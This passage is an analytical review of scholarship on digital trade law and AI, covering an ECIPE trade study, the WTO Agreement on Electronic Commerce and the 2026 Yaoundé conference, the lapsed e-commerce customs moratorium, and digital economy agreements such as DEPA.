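Soft clauses might still have effects if they help officials align their rules. Elena Sisto and Erik van der Marel tested this in a 2025 paper for ECIPE. They took 22 items from TAPED that they considered relevant to AI, in five groups: customs duties, data protection, data flows, newer data and AI issues, and intellectual property, which includes source code. They found 537 such provisions, about 60 per cent of them binding, in 137 agreements.

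The study used a 2021 European survey of how many firms in each sector used AI to identify the industries where the provisions should matter most. The sectors it counted as AI-intensive ranged from information technology, where 28 per cent of firms used AI, to sectors such as real estate, where 7 per cent did. It analysed exports in these sectors from 2000 to 2020 with a gravity model, the standard statistical method for estimating how a treaty changes trade between two countries. The model controlled for each country's conditions in each year, for lasting ties between each pair of countries and for the existing trend in their trade.

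Agreements with deep binding provisions were associated with about 13 per cent more trade in these sectors, and those with deep soft provisions with about 12 per cent more. These results would be a strong argument for soft law if they held up, but both estimates are significant only at the 10 per cent level, and they disappear when earlier or later values of the provisions are added to the model. In one of these checks, binding provisions appear to affect trade four years before they exist, which they should not, and that estimate is also significant at the 10 per cent level. A different version of the model, covering all sectors, gives statistically stronger results of a similar size.

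A larger problem is that only one of the 22 items the study counts as AI provisions is about a clause on AI itself. DEPA was signed in June 2020 and the Australia–Singapore agreement took effect that December, so trade data ending in 2020 contain almost no evidence about the effects of such clauses. The intellectual property group showed no significant effect in the main results, so they don't clearly support the claim that source-code clauses increase trade.

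Khorana and Mahate (2026), in *Rule-Makers, Rule-Takers, and Domestic Regulatory Space*, ask who decides what these treaties contain. They score 16 agreements, signed by 50 countries, on five subjects: privacy, cross-border data flows, open government data, the location of computing facilities and domestic data infrastructure. On each subject, an agreement can get up to five points each for how prominent the clause is, where it appears in the treaty and how binding it is. The average score was 30 out of 75. All 16 agreements covered data flows, but only four covered open government data and one covered domestic data infrastructure.

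The paper adds up each country's scores over time. It labels countries in the top quarter for both total score and speed of growth "rule-makers", and the rest "rule-takers". It argues that a small group of countries reuses its own templates, while latecomers accept commitments that may be hard to change when they later write AI laws. This danger is plausible, since a country that joins the CPTPP before it has thought about AI audits accepts Article 14.17 as it stands.

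The scores are weaker evidence for the argument than they appear. They measure how many strong treaties a country has signed, not whether it wrote them. Mexico has a higher total score than the United States, although American negotiators largely shaped the CPTPP text that Mexico signed. The index also doesn't score source-code or AI clauses and, like the ECIPE paper, is mainly a study of data rules that matter to AI. Burri's own figures support the concern about rule-takers more directly. Of the 231 agreements with digital trade provisions by November 2024, only 27 included a least developed country.

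### Human rights beyond privacy

Source code is one example in a broader argument that Burri makes in her Trade, Law and Development article. She contends that digital trade law has created a "false hierarchy" of rights, in which negotiators give much attention to privacy but little to equality, minority rights or free speech. In the case of the hiring tool, the EU's treaties strongly protect applicants' personal data but have no comparable clause for an applicant whom the tool rejects because of her sex.

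Burri doubts that trade law can do much for free speech, though some scholars once hoped that WTO rules could open censored markets. In *China–Audiovisual Products*, China could keep its censorship on grounds of public morals, provided it used a method that restricted trade less. Burri points out that in practice this meant having the state do the censoring itself.

Burri also criticizes a USMCA clause that limits the liability of online platforms for what their users post. The clause exports an American approach to speech to countries with different traditions, at a time when many governments want platforms to take more responsibility. It does not protect a company that helped create the content. Under that wording, it would probably not cover a chatbot's own answers, but it would probably cover an algorithm that only ranks other people's posts. Burri does not pursue this distinction, though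 she notes that regulators still have to deal with AI-generated speech.

Burri wants rules on data access and sharing so that companies in developing countries can build their own AI. Twelve treaties had provisions on digital inclusion when she wrote, up from five in 2022, but nearly all of them promise only cooperation. Asked whether this is enough, she again answers with a clear "no", because the provisions create no real obligations and offer little technical help.

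Burri's chapters on AI and cultural diversity, published in 2020 and 2024, connect AI to her older work on media and trade. Her two long 2025 articles, on human rights and on DEAs, treat AI mainly as something that uses data and code. They do not examine whether source-code clauses protect model weights, whether a government could require safety tests before a company releases a very capable general-purpose model, or how trade rules would apply to export controls on AI chips.

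## Which international rules does Burri favour?

Burri still prefers the WTO as the place to make rules on digital trade. A large group of its members has written a digital trade treaty, but the treaty has no rules on moving data, and she and her co-authors find it thin. They are more hopeful about digital economy agreements (DEAs), though they admit it is too early to say how much these achieve.

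### What a WTO treaty was meant to do

In January 2019 a group of WTO members announced that they would negotiate rules on electronic commerce among themselves. While the talks were under way, Burri (2020) gave a presentation listing new barriers to digital trade, including data localisation, privacy measures, censorship and cybersecurity. Some of these measures protect people and others mainly protect local companies, so a treaty could not ban them all.

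The following year Burri published *Towards a New Treaty on Digital Trade* in the *Journal of World Trade*. *A WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (Burri, 2023), which had circulated as a working paper since December 2021, examined the talks. She wrote that members broadly agreed it was "high time" to finish a treaty. It could settle questions that WTO law had left open, give governments a place to cooperate, and provide legal certainty and equity.

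Burri compared the members' proposals with the digital rules in the CPTPP, the USMCA, the EU's recent deals, RCEP and DEPA to assess whether the new treaty could deal with an economy that runs on data, now and in the future. That was a demanding test because the United States, the EU and China were all in the talks and disagree about how to do this. The negotiators' July 2024 text, published after the American retreat, has no rules on data flows, data localisation or source code.

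### What the agreement covers and leaves out

The WTO's *Declaration on Interim Arrangements for the Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2026) reproduces the Agreement on Electronic Commerce in full. Most of the agreement is about making ordinary online trade easier. A government may not reject a contract or signature just because it is electronic, unless its own law provides otherwise. Customs authorities must put their forms online and accept them electronically. Each party must have laws against deceptive online selling, measures against spam, and a legal framework for protecting personal data, though sector-specific privacy laws are enough to meet the data protection requirement.

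Other articles, such as those on cybersecurity and open government data, are soft, and governments mostly promise only to "endeavour" to act. The agreement does not mention AI. The closest it comes is a phrase in the preamble about the "safe and responsible development and use of digital technologies".

This agreement would not prohibit either of the earlier examples, the order to keep patient records in the country or the demand for a hiring tool's source code. It contains an exception that lets governments restrict data transfers to protect privacy, even though it doesn't require them to allow transfers. The exception could matter later, because the parties must review the agreement within two years of its entry into force and may then reopen issues left unresolved in the talks.

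Burri and colleagues call the agreement "DEA-minus", meaning that it covers fewer subjects than a DEA and makes weaker commitments on them. They write that leaving out data flows and localisation disconnects it from "the most critical domains of digital trade law". They expect it to do little to reduce fragmentation, so governments that want rules on those two subjects will still have to negotiate them elsewhere.

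The label is accurate, but a DEA usually has a handful of parties that already agree on much, whereas the WTO text has to suit members as different as China, the EU and Burkina Faso. Common rules on electronic signatures and customs forms are modest, but they are more useful to exporters when dozens of countries apply them.

Burri and colleagues do think the agreement is better than the DEAs, but only in its treatment of poorer countries. A developing country can choose which provisions it needs more time for, take up to five years and then add two more. For the first seven years, no other party can bring a dispute against a least developed country. The promise of help is weaker, because richer parties "agree to facilitate" support only on mutually agreed terms.

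### What happened in Yaoundé

The participants wanted to add the agreement to Annex 4 of the WTO's founding treaty, which holds agreements that bind only the members that accept them. Adding to the annex requires a consensus of all WTO members, so a single country can block it. The participants' requests in February and December 2025 both failed.

On 28 March 2026, at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, 66 members adopted interim arrangements to bring the agreement into force among themselves without that consensus, while they keep trying to add it to Annex 4. These members account for about 70 per cent of global trade, according to a joint statement published by Australia's foreign ministry (DFAT, 2026).

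The agreement needs 45 acceptances to take effect. An acceptance by the EU counts as 27, one for each member state, so 18 more would then be enough. The figure of 66 also includes the EU as 27.

As of June 2026, 67 members backed the interim arrangements and 73 supported the text, according to the WTO's *Members discuss preparations to bring E-Commerce Agreement into force by mid-2027*. The ambassador of Singapore, which coordinates the group with two other countries, called reaching 45 by mid-2027 "ambitious but feasible". National procedures take time. Switzerland's public consultation, for instance, runs from 14 October 2026 to 28 January 2027 (Ziegler, 2026, in *WTO*).

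The agreement's legal status is still in dispute. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) describes a long argument in the WTO's General Council that July. Pakistan had no problem with the contents but objected that the participants were using the WTO's director-general and staff without the other members' consent. India asked on what institutional basis the interim arrangements operate. The United States said the deal is not a WTO agreement.

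The director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, has agreed to hold the countries' acceptances and says international law allows this. When the General Council met again in October, the United States argued that she had no authority to do so and the EU defended her, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

The United States is right on the narrow legal point that the agreement is not part of WTO law until the members add it. But that does not make the agreement invalid, because states can conclude treaties with each other and this one creates no rights or obligations for countries that stay out. The participants have also copied the WTO's dispute procedure into an annex, with arbitrators hearing appeals, so they do not have to wait for the WTO's Appellate Body to function again. They still rely on WTO staff to service the agreement,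 however, and other members could contest that for years.

The United States had pressed for these talks in 2017, during the first Trump administration. It stayed out of the final deal partly because of the exceptions for security and personal data, according to Kanth, who reported from Yaoundé.

### Customs duties on electronic transmissions

At the same conference, members let the WTO's oldest digital commitment lapse. Since 1998 they had promised, for a limited period each time, not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions such as software, films and music sent over the internet. This moratorium expired for the first time on 30 March 2026, according to the World Economic Forum's *MC14 in Yaoundé* (2026).

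The dispute over the moratorium is partly about money. If a country charges a 10 per cent duty on imported film discs, it loses that revenue when viewers switch to a foreign streaming service, and the moratorium stops it from charging a duty on the stream instead. Poorer countries tend to rely more on customs revenue and to import more digital products than they export, so they have more reason to worry.

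Supporters of the moratorium can answer that a government may still charge a consumption tax, such as value-added tax, on streaming. That would raise money, but it would not protect local film-makers as a tariff can, because it applies to their services too. How much tariff revenue governments lose depends on which products count as digital and whether customs officials could value a stream.

In Yaoundé, governments disagreed about how long to extend the moratorium. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames Brazil and Turkey for blocking an extension to the end of 2030 that 164 members had accepted. Down To Earth's *WTO MC14* (2026) puts more of the blame on the United States, reporting that it first wanted a permanent ban and would not accept a limited extension, while Brazil would accept only about two years. The two accounts are compatible, because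 each side could have saved the moratorium by accepting the other's terms. The General Council did not revive it in October, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* describes it as "currently lapsed".

Digital Watch's *WTO Ministerial* points out that countries are free to introduce new tariffs only if no trade agreement binds them to a ban. All ten DEAs that Burri and colleagues studied make the ban permanent but let governments charge internal taxes.

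The Agreement on Electronic Commerce would also ban customs duties on electronic transmissions, with a review in its fifth year. It defines a transmission to include its content, so a government could not justify a duty on a streamed film by claiming to tax only the film. The ban applies only between parties, and the United States has not joined. A party with no other treaty banning such duties could therefore try to tax American streams, though it might then face a complaint under the WTO's most-favoured-nation rule.

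Burri and colleagues present the permanent ban as one of the core provisions of DEAs. They do not discuss lost revenue, which is a gap in their case for the model, because a country that signs a DEA permanently gives up this source of income. The lapse of the WTO's promise does support their argument about legal certainty, since companies trading between DEA parties kept their protection.

### The case for digital economy agreements

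Governments had concluded ten DEAs by November 2025, and six were in force. Singapore is a party to six of the ten. Burri and colleagues argue that negotiating DEAs separately from other trade issues lets governments cover more digital subjects and finish sooner. In an ordinary trade negotiation, a country might have to trade a rule on paperless customs against a cut in sugar quotas, and a dispute over farming can hold up everything else.

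They do not consider a drawback of limiting talks to digital trade. A country with little to gain from digital rules might accept them in return for better access to a rich country's food market, but in talks only about digital trade it has less to ask for.

DEAs take four legal forms.

| Form | Agreements |
|---|---|
| Independent of any PTA | US–Japan, DEPA |
| Linked to a PTA | UK–Ukraine, EU–Singapore, EU–Korea, EFTA–Singapore |
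| Linked to a PTA, with separate memoranda of understanding | Australia–Singapore, UK–Singapore, Korea–Singapore |
| Linked to a PTA, with binding annexes | African Continental Free Trade Area protocol |

An agreement's legal form affects what a government has promised. A DEA that amends a PTA usually comes under that treaty's exceptions and dispute procedure. The memoranda, of which Australia and Singapore signed nine, create no legal obligations, but they let officials work together on subjects such as AI or digital identity without waiting for parliamentary ratification. The eight annexes to the African protocol are part of the treaty and bind its parties.

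DEPA is the best example of an independent DEA. Its 65 provisions, compared with 18 in the CPTPP's digital chapter, are arranged in 16 modules on subjects such as data, digital identities and emerging technologies. Governments can join the whole agreement or copy single modules into other treaties. South Korea completed its accession in May 2024, and Peru had largely finished negotiating by January 2026. China and Canada began the accession process in 2022.

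Many DEA provisions, including those on AI, are soft. Burri and colleagues see this as a possible first step, because officials learn from working on a subject and the parties can make such provisions binding once they know what they want. A memorandum offers less, since it is not part of the treaty.

Their example of such hardening is the DEPA Protocol, which the parties introduced in 2023 and which took effect on 19 March 2024. DEPA's original text exempted four articles from its dispute procedure: those on data flows, data localisation, equal treatment of digital products, and products that use cryptography. The Protocol ended the exemption, so a party can now take a breach of any of these articles to arbitration. Burri and colleagues at one point refer to source code instead of cryptography, but their footnotes list the cryptography article, which must be correct because DEPA has no source-code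 clause.

The Protocol shows that parties can strengthen a DEA within a few years, but it is weak evidence that soft clauses become binding. All four articles deal with classic trade barriers, and three have close equivalents in the CPTPP, which already binds DEPA's founders. The change therefore matters most for newcomers such as South Korea, which is outside the CPTPP. DEPA's clause on AI is as soft as it was in 2020. Stronger evidence would be a binding duty that developed from a newer clause like this one, but Burri and colleagues do not give an example.

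### Practical effect and fragmentation

Burri and colleagues leave open whether DEAs have any real effect and whether they reduce the fragmentation of digital trade rules or make it worse.

On the first, they say the agreements are too new for a firm answer. They also agree with the trade analyst Deborah Elms that it is still unclear how the memoranda might support digital trade. The ECIPE study discussed earlier is of little help because its trade data end in 2020. For now, the case for DEAs rests on how governments negotiate them and what the texts contain.

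The EU's agreements with Singapore and South Korea somewhat reassure Burri and colleagues about fragmentation. Until 2024 the EU had no DEA, and most parties to DEAs also belonged to the CPTPP. Burri and colleagues think the two EU agreements prove that governments can cooperate on digital trade without agreeing on data governance. This is true, but the disagreement then moves into the agreements' exceptions. For example, Singapore has promised to let data flow to both Australia and the EU, but on different conditions.

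Fritz and Giardini argue that countries' rules can discourage digital trade simply because they differ, even when none of them discriminates against foreigners, and that neither the WTO nor digital trade agreements do enough about it. Suppose Australia, Britain and South Korea each required a different bias test for hiring software. A developer would have to pass all three tests even if each country treated local and foreign companies alike, so a ban on discriminating against foreign companies would not help. The cooperation clauses on AI might help if they led the three regulators to accept each other's tests, and this is probably the best argument for having them.

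### Policy space and poorer countries

Critics of digital trade treaties fear that governments will give up policies they later need. DEAs give some grounds for this fear, because all except the US–Japan agreement are explicitly or implicitly subject to dispute settlement. Burri and colleagues reply that the treaties also contain many safeguards. For example, the EU's agreements let the parties reassess the data-flow rules within three years, and the EFTA–Singapore agreement lets a government take measures it considers necessary to protect power grids, water supplies and other critical public infrastructure from attack. The WTO agreement is less restrictive still, and a party can leave it on 60 days' notice.

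Governments may also gain less than it seems from the freedom to keep data within their borders. Maciel argues that local data centres do not by themselves create a local digital industry, and that governments also need measures such as competition policy to change who profits from data.

The complaint that DEAs leave out poorer countries is harder to answer, because most parties to these agreements are rich. The main exception is the African protocol, which still needs 22 ratifications to take effect. Burri and colleagues expect more developing countries to be brought in by the Association of Southeast Asian Nations' digital agreement, on which negotiators reached substantial agreement in October 2025. Maciel likewise sees regional cooperation as a possible way for poorer countries to offset their weak bargaining position.

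Regional agreements can also openly favour local companies. The African protocol is the only DEA that provides for rules of origin, which define what counts as an African company, platform or content and so determine who receives preferential treatment. But an African government that wants access to the European or American market will still have to negotiate with a much stronger partner. In those negotiations, the WTO agreement's longer deadlines and immunity from disputes offer more protection than most DEAs do.

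### Trade law and other AI rules

Burri treats trade law as only one part of AI governance. In the DEA article, she and her co-authors say governments can use these treaties to cooperate on subjects beyond trade, including some on which binding promises are still impossible or premature. The AI clauses follow this approach by leaving governments to decide what an AI developer must do.
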